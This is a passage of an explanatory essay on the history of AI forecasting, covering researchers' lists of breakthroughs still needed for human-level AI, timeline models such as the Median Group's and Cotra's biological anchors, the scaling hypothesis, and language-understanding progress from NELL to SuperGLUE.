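He allowed that machines might reach these goals differently from a child, so success by another method would count. But he refused to define tests for the goals, because developers train systems to pass tests. Instead, informed people would judge a system after spending a long time with it. This keeps narrow successes from counting, but it also lets informed people disagree indefinitely about whether a system has reached a goal.

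In *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI*, Grace (2016) reports that Bach, a cognitive scientist, thought researchers still had to understand "around 12-200 regularities like backpropagation", as well as how a mind represents things and how its parts fit together. Bach based the range on known gaps and on the complexity of the human genome. He thought reinforcement learning with enormous computing power would not be enough because, in his view, most of what is interesting about human minds and motives comes from our primate ancestry. Still, he considered AI's huge funding permanent and thought forecasters should take it into account.

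### Whether to build it in

Deep learning researchers disputed the proposed ways of supplying the missing abilities more than the lists themselves. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) replied for DeepMind that they agreed with Lake and colleagues' ingredients but wanted machines to acquire them with as little hand-engineering as possible. Physics and psychology are mature sciences, so a programmer can write down a model of falling blocks or of simple goals, but nobody could do the same for Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Lake's hand-built program for handwritten characters needed much less training than a network, but Botvinick and colleagues pointed out that its designers had put their own experience into it. The paper also described networks with a memory that could take in new information at once, without changing their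 weights.

Marcus got a rougher reception. The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works* quotes a tweet by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that Marcus "barely addresses the accomplishments of deep learning". Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports the rest of the exchange. Dietterich argued that deep learning forms internal representations as well as mapping inputs to outputs, and that it translated better than any symbolic AI had. LeCun agreed, suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with learning from labels, and said he had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. Others shared some of Marcus's doubts, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had argued that learning that ignores causes cannot reach human level.

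The most influential reply to the lists, though it addressed none of them directly, was Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He described a recurring pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build human knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually a method that relies on search or learning overtakes the system by using far more computation.

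The explanation is the falling price of computing. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, it buys less than three times as much by the end of a three-year project, and adding knowledge by hand may be the quickest way to improve a program in that time. Over 20 years, it buys about a thousand times as much. Sutton concluded that because the contents of minds are endlessly complex, researchers should stop building in their ideas about space, objects or other agents and build in only methods that can discover such things.

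Sutton's argument counts against Marcus's built-in modules and the "structured modules" that Brooks wanted. It does not refute most of the entries on the lists, since a machine may need a causal model and still get it by learning. It also does not show that the learning methods of 2019 were good enough. Sutton himself says that success in Go took learning from self-play as well as search, so faster computers alone were not enough. His examples are also cases in which methods that relied on computation had already succeeded.

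Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that image networks succeed partly because people designed convolution into them, which applies the same weights at every position so that the network can recognise an object anywhere in the picture. People also design the rest of the network and assemble the training data, so human ingenuity is still needed, but in different places. Sutton had already made an exception for convolution, and a design that helps with every picture is much closer to his general methods than a module for seeing colours. Brooks also objected to the computing and power this approach required. Chips were improving more slowly, only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20. He underestimated how much those companies would go on to spend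 on training.

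## 2019: Stuart Russell's list, and where the lists agreed

Later in 2019, Russell published his own list in *Human Compatible*, a book mostly about how people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He named four conceptual breakthroughs that human-level AI still needed: language understanding with common sense, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, the discovery of new actions, and the ability to manage its own mental activity.

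Marcus and Lake's group had asked what deep learning lacked. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, asked what the whole field lacked, so his list could leave out things that neural networks couldn't do but other methods could. Martin Ford's 2018 interview *Stuart J. Russell* covers what he thought the field already had. A neural network is in effect a circuit, and payroll software written as a circuit would run to billions of pages. Programming languages and formal logic, which had existed for decades, express the same rules compactly. Probabilistic programming can also represent uncertainty. A person writes a model of how a process works, including what is uncertain about it, and a general-purpose algorithm combines the model with data to infer what probably happened. One such system monitors the nuclear test-ban treaty. It models how seismic waves travel and how noisy the detectors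 are, and uses the raw signals to infer which events took place, where and how deep.

Russell did not expect scaling to supply the rest. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Human Compatible Quotes*, he wrote that running a poorly designed algorithm on a faster computer just means "you get the wrong answer more quickly". In the Ford interview, he argued that to learn to build a factory from examples, a network would need billions of records of how people had built them, and no such records exist. This is a good argument against training a network on factories alone, but a weaker one against a network that has learned from text about almost everything, including engineering.

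### The four entries

Russell illustrated the problem of language and common sense with an easy example, a fourth-grade science question about whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass would be the best surface for a roller-skate race. Answering it requires understanding the sentences and knowing that people will be wearing the skates, that the surface is for the skaters and not the spectators, and that "best" means smooth and hard, though it might mean something else if sadistic army trainers were planning the race. Russell saw a circular problem, because reading requires knowledge, most of which comes from reading.

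Russell's hard case was to read the documents available up to 1973 and judge how likely Congress was to impeach President Nixon. No document contains the answer, so a reader has to combine testimony, constitutional law and the interests of individual politicians, much of which isn't in the documents. In the Ford interview, he asked for a machine that could read a chemistry textbook and then solve exam problems, showing its derivations. He said AI lacked a clear way to turn language into "knowledge structures" that a reasoning program could use. That describes a mechanism, so a system that passed the exam without such structures would have bypassed that part of the entry.

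Russell expected a large jump once machines could read at all. According to another passage on Goodreads, a machine with basic reading skills would finish everything people have ever written by lunchtime, while keeping up with new print alone would take 200,000 people reading full time.

Russell's example of cumulative learning was the detection of gravitational waves in 2015. The detector uses laser light to compare the lengths of two four-kilometre arms, which a passing wave changes by far less than the width of a proton. Nobody could have made this discovery by training a network on raw data, because they needed theories of gravity and light to know what to build and what signal to look for. The physicists started from concepts that others had developed over centuries, and Russell wanted machines that could likewise use what they know to learn from new information. *If We Succeed* (Russell,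 2022) defines general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to perform well wherever people can. A system that needs millions of examples for each new task doesn't meet that definition, however well it eventually performs.

Brooks, by contrast, had used the same discovery to illustrate how long a breakthrough can take even after its method has been outlined. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916. Rainer Weiss sketched the successful method in 1967, when lasers and computers were already in commercial use, but the detection took another 48 years. Brooks suspected that human-level AI was harder and would take hundreds of years.

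Russell called the discovery of actions the most important step towards human-level AI. He told getAbstract that AlphaGo could think 60 or more moves ahead, but that driving to work involves tens of millions of motor control decisions. A person has some 600 muscles, and if each can receive ten commands a second, looking 60 commands ahead covers only a hundredth of a second. People cope by planning at several levels. They decide to drive to work, then choose a route, and work out how to move the steering wheel once they are on the road.

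Planning in levels makes the search much smaller. If a task takes 20 steps, with two options at each, a planner that considers every sequence must examine about a million. If it can divide the task into four stages of five steps, with two options for each stage, it first compares 16 overall plans. It then compares 32 ways to carry out each of the four stages in the plan it picked, for a total of 144 possibilities. This works only if the stages are well chosen. Planning programs in 2019 relied on people to choose them, and Russell's question was where the stages come from.

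His test case was a robot that discovers standing up. Researchers could already train a simulated robot to stand by rewarding it for doing so. Russell wanted the robot to find out for itself that standing up is useful, because it could then walk or see over a wall, and to use standing up as a single step in later plans.

Managing mental activity is close to what McCarthy called introspection. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell* (2018), Russell explained that the tree of possible continuations in a game is larger than the number of atoms in the universe. Programs and people can examine only a small fraction of it, and they play well if they choose the right fraction. AlphaGo was good at choosing which positions to examine, but examining positions was the only kind of thinking it did. Someone deciding whether to accept a job might compare salaries, call a friend who works there, or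 conclude that further thought won't help. Russell wanted machines that could choose among such different kinds of thinking and spend their time on whichever would most help the decision.

Russell also looked for what was missing by taking a successful system and asking what it assumes. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, assumes that the whole board is visible, the rules are known and nothing happens by chance, so it could not play poker or drive a car. He told Ford that if researchers could gradually remove these limitations, they would eventually have a system that could learn to operate in almost any circumstances. McCarthy's complaint about bounded informatic situations was much the same, though it was about programs based on logic.

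### Whether four would be enough

Russell expected that "not very many more" problems would remain after these four. This is hard to check in advance, because researchers often discover an obstacle only after removing the one before it.

His list also leaves open how capable an AI would be with only three of the four breakthroughs. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI that understands language, learns cumulatively and discovers actions but manages its thinking badly. The post suggests that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano would expect this AI to be reasonably capable, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would expect it to be much less capable. If the first view is right, each breakthrough brings a visible gain, and forecasters can watch AI approach human level. If the abilities are of little use until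 all four are present, AI could look limited until shortly before it reaches human level.

Russell declined to derive a date from the list. He told Ford that breakthroughs of this kind have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines, so nobody can predict their timing quantitatively. He again gave Szilard's chain reaction as an example. He also thought there would be no clear threshold to put a date on, because machines would overtake people in different areas at different times.

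He did have a personal estimate, though. At a meeting of the World Economic Forum, he said that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime and added that this was strictly off the record. The *Daily Telegraph* published the remark less than two hours later, with pictures of Terminator robots (Dihal, 2020, *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*). In the book, Russell gave his timeline as about eighty years.

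He did not expect a much longer wait, because he thought researchers understood the missing ideas well enough to describe them and probably more talented people than ever were working on them. He compared the size of the remaining breakthroughs to that of "a dozen" from AI's previous 60 years. At the old rate, four more would take 20 years if he meant that each was about as big as one of the dozen, or 60 years if he meant that together they equalled the dozen.

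### Six lists side by side

The table compares Russell's list with McCarthy's, the three from the previous section, and one by Pearl. Pearl's 2018 paper on the limits of machine learning describes seven tasks that all depend on a causal model. An empty cell means the author did not list the gap.

| Gap | McCarthy | Lake and colleagues | Marcus | Brooks | Pearl | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
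| Common sense | Central entry | Intuitive physics and psychology | Open-ended inference | Needed for reading | | Paired with language |
| Language understanding | | | Nested clauses, inference from text | Reading a book, following speech | | Yes |
| Abstraction, or building from parts | Approximate concepts | Compositionality | Hierarchical structure | | | Levels of action |
| Cause and effect | Effects of actions | Causality | Causation versus correlation | Simulation, for repairs | The whole list | |
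| Building on earlier learning | Elaboration tolerance | Learning-to-learn | Transfer, prior knowledge | | Transfer between settings | Cumulative learning |
| Built-in knowledge | | Learned or built in | Yes | Structured modules | Causal assumptions | |
| Symbols | His method | | Yes | | Causal diagrams | Already available |
| Perception and dexterity | | | | Yes | | |
| Understanding other people | | Intuitive psychology | | Yes | | |
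| Managing one's own thinking | Introspection | Speed of thought | | | | Yes |
| Discovering actions | | | | | | Yes |

Common sense, cause and effect, and building on earlier learning each appear in some form on five of the six lists, and abstraction appears on four. The authors agree much less about the rest. Only Brooks lists perception and dexterity, and only Marcus lists symbols as a missing piece that developers must add to neural networks.

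Many of the less common entries come from the author's own specialty. Brooks built robots, Marcus published a book on symbols and neural networks in 2001, and Pearl developed much of the mathematics of causal models. Russell co-wrote a book in 1991 on limited rationality, or how to decide well without time to think everything through, and nearly thirty years later he listed managing one's own thinking as a missing breakthrough. Specialists may notice gaps that others overlook, but they may also overrate the problems they have spent their careers on, and the table doesn't show which happened here.

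Russell's list has no entry for cause and effect, so that cell in the table is empty, but he did not think the subject unimportant. In *If We Succeed* he credits Pearl and others with developing Bayesian networks, and he counts their causal extension among the tools AI already has. Pearl was listing what machine learning lacked, so he and Russell could differ in the table even if they agreed about what a machine needs and which methods exist.

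The row for abstraction overstates the agreement. When Marcus wrote that deep learning could not handle hierarchy, he mainly meant sentences. In "The keys that the man next door lost are on the table", one clause sits inside another, and the reader must work out that the keys, not the man, are on the table. Russell's hierarchy consists of actions, such as a week-long project that contains a day's work, which contains typing a paragraph. A program might read nested clauses perfectly and still be unable to plan a week-long project. Lake and colleagues' compositionality is different again because it concerns new concepts. These abilities might share a mechanism, but none of the lists shows that they do, and progress on one need not bring progress on the others.

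A reader can also miss agreement between lists that use different words. McCarthy's "introspection" and Russell's "managing mental activity" have no word in common but largely describe the same gap.

### How independent the authors were

In August 2019, shortly before Russell's book came out, the research group AI Impacts collected and compared published arguments that AI needs qualitatively new ideas. Its *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* leaves out claims that a machine might perform as well as people but lack something internal, such as consciousness.

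The compilation supports the top half of the table. It cites Lake and colleagues, Marcus and Pearl for causal models, Lake and colleagues and Marcus for transfer, and Brooks, Marcus and Davis for common sense. It has no entry for understanding other people, managing one's own thinking or discovering actions, and it mentions manipulation only as an example of a task unsolved for decades. The compilers started from critics of current methods whom they already knew, and they did not cite McCarthy. A different starting point would probably have produced a different list.

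AI Impacts names eight specific obstacles, counting innate knowledge and the need for huge amounts of data. It cites Marcus, alone or with Davis, for all eight, and for four of them it cites nobody else. A good share of the objections therefore come from one person, so a reader who counts obstacles may overestimate how many separate objections the field has.

These researchers also read one another's work. Marcus used Lake's experiments with Baroni as evidence, and he and Lake's group both discussed PhysNet, the network that predicted whether towers of blocks would fall. In 2022 Russell quoted McCarthy's remark about 1.7 Einsteins and said it "remains true today".

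Agreement among authors can be much weaker evidence if they have read the same work. Suppose each author is twice as likely to list a gap when closing it requires a new idea as when it doesn't. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a new idea is required, and then learns that five authors independently listed the gap, should raise that estimate to 97 percent. If four of the five repeated the first, the estimate should be 67 percent.

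The real authors fall somewhere between these cases. Their agreement about common sense is among the more independent, because McCarthy came to the problem through logic in the 1950s, Brooks through robots, and Lake's group partly through experiments with infants. But they all looked for gaps by noticing what people find easy and machines find hard. That comparison shows what current machines cannot do, but not whether a known method would learn to do it at a much larger scale. On that question, the authors' agreement rested mostly on similar intuitions about how far deep learning could go.

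## 2016 to 2020: turning a list into a date

Russell thought human-level AI was several breakthroughs away but wouldn't derive a date from that. To get a date, a forecaster has to estimate how many breakthroughs are missing, how often they arrive, and whether one of them might solve several problems. Between 2016 and 2020 a few people made such estimates, while others argued that computing power might be the only thing missing.

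### The size of a breakthrough

In 2017 Sarah Constantin, a mathematician by training, argued that making deep learning systems bigger and adjusting them step by step would not produce human-level AI. If it came within a hundred years or so, she expected a conceptual breakthrough to be the cause. Her examples of major advances were neural networks (1957) and backpropagation (1974). Her examples of minor ones included the LSTM (1997), a network design that can retain information over a long sequence, and the neural Turing machine (2016), a network with a separate memory. She thought it very unlikely that AI would reach human level without at least some further minor advances.

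The forecast depends heavily on how large an advance must be to count as a breakthrough. Two major advances in the 60 years to 2017 is one every 30 years, so five more would take 150 years. Constantin named three minor advances from the last 20 of those years, and at that rate five more would take about 33 years. She named them only as examples, and a full list of minor advances would shorten the estimate further.

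Constantin's argument concerned general statements such as "All men are mortal". To give that statement a probability, a system must first settle what counts as a man. If its data are images of 64 by 64 pixels, it has to divide them into men and everything else in a way that still works when the images are 128 by 128 pixels. She called a category that survives such changes a concept, as opposed to a cluster of images that look alike, and she thought researchers didn't know how to build concepts into machine learning. She added that a neural network is a simplified kind of probabilistic model, so if researchers can't solve a problem with probabilistic models in general, they can't solve it with neural networks either, except where the networks' greater size and speed help.

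That is a big exception. Training might also produce concepts that nobody designed. Constantin considered this possibility but doubted it, pointing out that people had understood a good deal about vision before they built networks for it, and that bigger drug-screening programmes had not reliably led to more successful drugs. The drug comparison is fairly weak, because a screening programme does not improve with each failure as a network does during training.

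In 2018 remarks quoted in Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won't solve AI*, Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, described deep learning as one component of a solution and said AI would need "another dozen or half-a-dozen breakthroughs" like it. He did not say how long a breakthrough takes. DeepMind wanted its systems to reason with symbols, as people do in mathematics, language and logic, and to learn from less data.

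### From a count to a waiting time

Suppose that insights arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year, and that human-level AI needs k more of them, one after another. The wait for each insight has a mean of 1/r years and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1/r as well. The means add up, and so do the squares of the standard deviations. The whole wait therefore has

mean = k/r and standard deviation = √k/r

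If one insight arrives every 8 years on average and five are missing, the mean wait for all five is 40 years, with a standard deviation of about 18. The expected number of insights in any ten years is 10/8 = 1.25, and the chance of getting exactly n is e^(−1.25) × 1.25ⁿ/n!. The chances for n from 0 to 4 add up to 99 percent, which leaves about a 1 percent chance that all five arrive within ten years.

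The spread of possible waits grows more slowly than the mean, so a longer list gives a relatively more precise date. The middle 90 percent of possible waits spans a factor of 58 when one insight is missing, but less than a factor of five when five are missing. McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years therefore fits his remark that perhaps "all we lack is one Einstein" better than his long lists, unless he was also very unsure about the rate.

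Russell's estimate of a dozen breakthroughs in 60 years works out to one every five years. At that rate, the six to twelve in Hassabis's count would take 30 to 60 years on average, which gives dates between 2048 and 2078. The same calculation puts the chance of getting all twelve within ten years at about one in 730,000. That is too confident, because it treats both the count and the rate as exactly right. The chance of a short wait depends mostly on how likely the list is to be wrong. If there is even a 1 percent chance that only one breakthrough is missing, the chance of finishing within ten years is nearly 0.9 percent, more than 6,000 times as high.

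### The Median Group's model

The Median Group, a small research group with members from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and elsewhere, published a model in 2018 and revised it in 2019. Instead of counting the missing insights, the group counted those that researchers had already found and asked what share of the total they made up. The dataset went back to Han dynasty China, according to the forum post *More Insight Timelines*.

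The group defined an insight as an advance in understanding that lets AI do more with the same resources. They assumed that human-level AI depends on accumulating such insights and that computing power alone would not be enough. According to a later review of the model by the research organisation Epoch AI, the group counted discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, so Constantin's minor advances were about significant enough to qualify. The total had grown roughly linearly since 1945, and the group extended that trend into the future.

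Let f be the share already found, and let T be the number of years it would take to find the existing stock again at the current rate. The remaining wait is then

T × (1 − f)/f

If T is 80 years, someone who thinks researchers have found 80 percent of the insights should expect to wait 20 years. At 50 percent the wait is 80 years, and at 20 percent it is 320. The estimate depends almost entirely on the share already found, which nobody can look up.

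Users of the model could enter their own beliefs about the share or use a Pareto distribution, which gives substantial probability to very large totals. If researchers have found n insights, the chance that human-level AI needs more than x in total is (n/x)^α, where a smaller α makes large totals more likely. The chance of reaching human-level AI before the number of insights doubles is therefore 1 − 2^(−α). If it has not arrived by then, the chance for the next doubling is the same, but at a constant rate of discovery each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

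With T = 80 and α = 0.23, for example, the chance of success in the first 80 years is about 15 percent. If there is no success by then, the chance is 15 percent again over the next 160 years, and if that period also fails, 15 percent over the next 320. Reaching even odds takes more than four of these periods, or about 1,550 years in total. The group's own results look similar. Epoch AI, which interpolated some of the figures, gives them as a 4 percent chance by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 15 percent by 2100, with a median after the year 3000.

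Most of that long wait comes from extrapolating in a straight line. If the stock of insights instead doubled every 20 years, because the number of researchers kept growing, the same distribution would reach even odds in about 87 years. Epoch AI points out that the line could also be too optimistic, since researchers may have found the easiest insights first. People often recognise an important idea only years later, so a list drawn up in 2018 probably missed some recent insights and made the latest part of the line too flat.

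When eight Epoch AI staff members divided their trust among five forecasting models, they gave this one 3 percent on average, and two gave it none.

### One method for several gaps

The 1 percent chance in the worked example assumes that the five missing insights are separate. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that they are not, and that one new method would supply all five. The chance that at least one insight arrives within ten years is 1 − e^(−1.25), or 71 percent. The chance of having everything within ten years is then

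0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.01 ≈ 0.15

The possibility of a shared solution raises the chance of human-level AI within ten years from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, but lowers the median only from 37 years to 32. If the five insights were all separate but arrived every four years on average instead of every eight, the mean would fall from 40 years to 20, but the ten-year chance would rise only to 11 percent. For a forecast of the next decade, it therefore helps to ask whether the gaps have a common cause before counting them.

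Marcus thought many of his ten limits shared a cause, so a forecaster who entered k = 10 for his list would count much the same problem several times.

Assuming independence causes trouble in other forecasts too. One model that Epoch AI reviewed forecasts when whole brain emulation, the simulation of an entire human brain on a computer, will be possible. It separately estimates when the hardware, money, brain scans and neuroscience will be ready, and takes the latest date. Epoch AI objects that the four are probably linked, since better scans would speed up neuroscience.

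### If no new idea is needed

In November 2016 alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the name "prosaic AGI" to an AI that can replicate human behaviour without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought there was a reasonable chance, more than 10 percent, that people would build one. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.

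Christiano argued partly from the record of learning algorithms over the previous 30 years, much as Sutton did later. He also noted that researchers could already write a reinforcement learning program that might become superhuman, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment. He raised this possibility to help decide what to work on, not to predict that it would happen. Since researchers already knew roughly what such a system would look like, he wanted them to study how to make it do what people want.

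Even a modest probability that no breakthrough is missing can matter more to a forecast than the whole list. If there is a 10 percent chance that nothing is missing, and in that case developers have a 50 percent chance of building human-level AI within ten years, then the overall ten-year chance is at least 5 percent, however long the list is.

### The scaling hypothesis

Few people defended the stronger claim that known methods were probably enough until OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. That month the writer Gwern Branwen (2020) argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can just train larger and larger networks. Branwen expected more sophisticated behaviour to appear because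 it is the easiest way for a network to do well on all its data.

Branwen's explanation starts with a model's error in predicting text, measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. A model that has learned letter frequencies gets down to about 5, and at around 2 its sentences begin to make sense. After that, improvements reduce the error only slightly. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, reduces it by less than 0.02 bits. People achieve about 0.7 bits, and Branwen argued that a model could match them only by getting the hard cases right. It would have to predict that ice cream in a freezer stays frozen, keep track of which characters are dead, and follow the schemes of a dozen dinner guests.

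These cases require common sense, causal reasoning and an understanding of other people, which the critics had listed as separate gaps. If Branwen was right, each gap adds a little to the same prediction error, so training that reduces the error works on all of them together. That would explain how one method could supply everything.

The argument does not show that the method will work in practice, and Branwen had not found it convincing before GPT-3. The subtle cases might be so rare that learning them would take more text than exists, or the networks might stop improving because abstraction needs a different design. Branwen's view changed because the returns to scale had continued. Branwen had thought they might flatten at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 was well past that size and still followed the trend.

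The curve was also of little use for predicting dates. OpenAI's fitted formula for the prediction error was 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, which gives an error of 1.73. A thousand times as much compute would reduce the error to 1.24. Branwen wrote that he didn't know what new abilities that improvement would bring.

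Branwen contrasted this view with a "weak scaling hypothesis" attributed to DeepMind, in which each part of a mind can be scaled up but researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each part. Branwen guessed that this would take DeepMind another decade or two. Finding Hassabis's 6 to 12 breakthroughs in that time would mean one every 10 to 40 months, faster than Russell's rate of one every five years.

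### Cotra's forecast from computing power

Some forecasters had long preferred to estimate when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the operations per second of computers and the brain, and in 1988 he predicted human-level AI for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, developed this approach much further in a 2020 report on "biological anchors". She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a system with abilities comparable to a brain's, rather than how much a brain performs each second. One anchor was the total computation a human brain performs as a person grows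 up, and another was the total computation in the evolution that produced the brain. Others started from the number of parameters in the brain or the genome. The estimates ran from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations, and the lowest was about three times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

She then estimated when developers could afford that much computing, based on its falling price, growth in spending, and improvements in algorithms. In a simplified example, if developers can afford 10²⁴ operations today and these trends together multiply their effective computing power by ten every three years, they reach 10³⁴ in 30 years and 10⁵² in 84. Cotra weighted each anchor and combined the results. Epoch AI puts her median at 2052, with an 8 percent chance by 2030 and 78 percent by 2100.

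Cotra treated missing ideas mainly as a trend toward more efficient algorithms. A better algorithm gets the same result from less computing, so she counted it as if developers had bought more. This works well for an idea that makes training twice as efficient, but less well for the kind that Constantin and Russell had in mind, without which no affordable amount of computing would be enough.

Two of Cotra's estimates suggest that she expected missing breakthroughs to cause little delay. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post about a 2022 forecasting tournament, lists her estimates as about a 46 percent chance that the necessary computing power would be attainable by 2050 and a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by the same year. Someone who saw missing breakthroughs as a separate obstacle would normally put the chance of transformative AI well below the chance of having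 enough computing power. Cotra put it slightly above, so she must have thought that other routes to transformative AI roughly offset any delay from missing ideas.

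## 2018 to 2026: language understanding and common sense

Language understanding was the first of the listed gaps in which AI made rapid progress, and that progress began before Russell's book was published. Russell described a circle in which reading needs knowledge that comes mostly from reading. In principle, a program could start with a small supply of facts, far fewer than Cyc's staff typed in over decades, and use what it learned from easy texts to read harder ones. In practice, Russell wrote, such a program tends to pick up mostly false facts, which make it misread the next text.

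### A program that learned from its own reading

Russell's example was the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, which began reading the web around the clock at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2010. Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues gave it 500 million web pages, hundreds of categories such as "sport" and "athlete", and relations such as which athlete plays which sport, with about a dozen examples of each category and relation (*Never-Ending Learning*, 2018). If NELL had Pittsburgh and Detroit as examples of cities, it could find that both often follow the words "mayor of". It would then class Toledo as a city because Toledo follows those words too, and use Toledo to learn more phrases.

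The designers knew that mistakes could spread, so they made NELL's methods check one another. One method used the spelling of a phrase, another the words around it and a third the layout of the page, and NELL favoured conclusions they agreed on. It also had rules, such as one that a beverage cannot be a city. In all, more than a million constraints connected some 4,100 tasks it was learning.

By July 2017 NELL had stored 117 million statements, but only 3.8 million of them, about 3 percent, with high confidence. Some mistakes had spread anyway. It classed internet cookies as baked goods, and because people delete both cookies and files, it classed computer files as baked goods too. It learned that "quarterback" is a position in a sports team, but it also classed phrases ending in "layer", including "cloud layer", as team positions.

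Russell's description of a downward spiral is a little too harsh, since NELL's accuracy improved between 2010 and 2016. But people had to make 85,088 corrections in its first 802 rounds of learning, and new facts became harder to find. After collecting common emotions such as gladness, NELL moved on to less common terms such as "cavilingness".

Such a loop can stall when errors in a program's knowledge cause it to misread more. Suppose a program misreads 5 percent of statements even when everything it knows is true, and each percentage point of error in its knowledge adds half a point to that rate. If it rebuilds its knowledge in every round, its error settles at 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10 percent. If each point adds 0.9 points, the error settles at 50 percent. If each adds a full point, the error keeps growing until almost everything is false. NELL could not measure its own error, because it could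 check only whether its statements agreed with one another. Mitchell and colleagues point out that consistent mistakes pass that check as well as truths do.

### How next-word prediction got round the circle

A language model avoids this problem because it learns from the word the writer put next, rather than from its own conclusions. For example, the passage "Ana left the ice cream on the car seat. An hour later it had" continues with "melted".

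1. Before training, each of, say, 50,000 possible words gets about the same probability. The error on a word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually comes next. Here that is about 15.6 bits.
2. Training first picks up patterns that occur everywhere, such as that a participle often follows "had". The network needs no knowledge of the world for this.
3. Most of the remaining error now concerns which participle comes next. Nearby words help, since "melted" is more common than "barked" in passages about ice cream.
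4. But those words also favour "melted" in Branwen's case of ice cream in a freezer. To predict both passages well, the network has to treat a freezer and a car seat differently. If this raises the probability of "melted" from 1/8 to 1/2, the error falls from 3 bits to 1.
5. Weights that capture what warmth does to frozen things also reduce the error on passages about snowmen and thawing pipes, so training strengthens them.

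The network therefore learns to read and learns about the world at the same time, through the same adjustments, and nobody has to decide in advance what counts as a fact. Training also tends to correct errors in what the network has learned, because they lead to bad predictions. A network that confused internet cookies with food, for example, would be bad at predicting what people do after deleting them. In the arithmetic above, errors in the program's knowledge no longer add to the errors in its training answers, because people wrote those answers before the program existed.

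But the corrections come from text, not from the world. If most people who write about a subject make the same mistake, a model lowers its prediction error by repeating it.

Russell suspected that no single breakthrough would turn the spiral upwards. He expected help from hand-coded knowledge, richer ways to represent facts and better handling of uncertainty. Language models do handle uncertainty, since every prediction is a set of probabilities, but they didn't need hand-coded knowledge or a hand-designed way to represent facts.

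### Exams and benchmarks

Russell took his question about the best surface for a roller-skate race from Project Aristo, which the Allen Institute for AI had started in 2014 to build a program that could pass school science exams. About a month before his book came out, *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo had scored 91.6 percent on New York's Grade 8 questions and more than 83 percent on its Grade 12 questions. The best system of 2016 had scored 59.3 percent at Grade 8. One question was what happens to the particles in a block of iron when the block melts. The answer is that they move faster, and to work that out a student needs to know some physics and that melting something involves heating it.

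Aristo combined eight methods. Some searched for a sentence that stated the answer and others linked facts together, but most of the improvement came from two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Both had learned by filling in missing words, a task similar to next-word prediction. The developers trained them further on exam questions and gave them relevant sentences from a search engine along with each new question.

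The score covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the Grade 8 exam. The test contained 119 of them, so Aristo got 109 right. To check whether Aristo was exploiting quirks in the answer options, the developers trained a model on the options alone. This model scored 38 percent across all their exam questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so Aristo must have got most of its score from the questions themselves. When they doubled the number of options and chose the new ones to fool Aristo, its scores fell by about 10 percent. In 17 of the 30 mistakes they examined, the search had found nothing to support the right answer, and Aristo chose wrongly despite having good evidence in only four. The developers did not suggest that Aristo reasoned as a student would.

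GLUE, a broader test that researchers released in 2018, combined nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. The estimated human score was 87.1. By early July 2019 a language model called XLNet had reached 88.4, and researchers had already prepared a harder replacement, SuperGLUE. According to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, the best model was nearly 20 points behind people when SuperGLUE appeared. Models passed the human score of 89.8 less than two years later. According to Endicott's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, a Google system scored 90.2 on January 5, 2021, and a Microsoft system scored 90.3 the next day.

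Both human scores came from crowd workers with brief training, so a careful reader might well do better. The winning systems had also been trained on thousands of examples of most tasks. *DeBERTa*, the paper describing Microsoft's model, reports that a single copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large but was given only a few examples of each task in its prompt, and it scored about 72. Endicott quotes Microsoft's own researchers as saying that people are extremely good at solving a new task with little or no demonstration. In 2021, then, models could match people only on language tasks they had been trained for.

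In the spring of 2022 Russell still called language models' understanding "brittle and often parrot-like", although they were trained on thousands of times more text than any person reads. He thought the field would probably return over the next decade to systems built from separate modules based on logic and probability. So far the leading systems are still large neural networks, though many of them use separate tools such as search engines and program interpreters.

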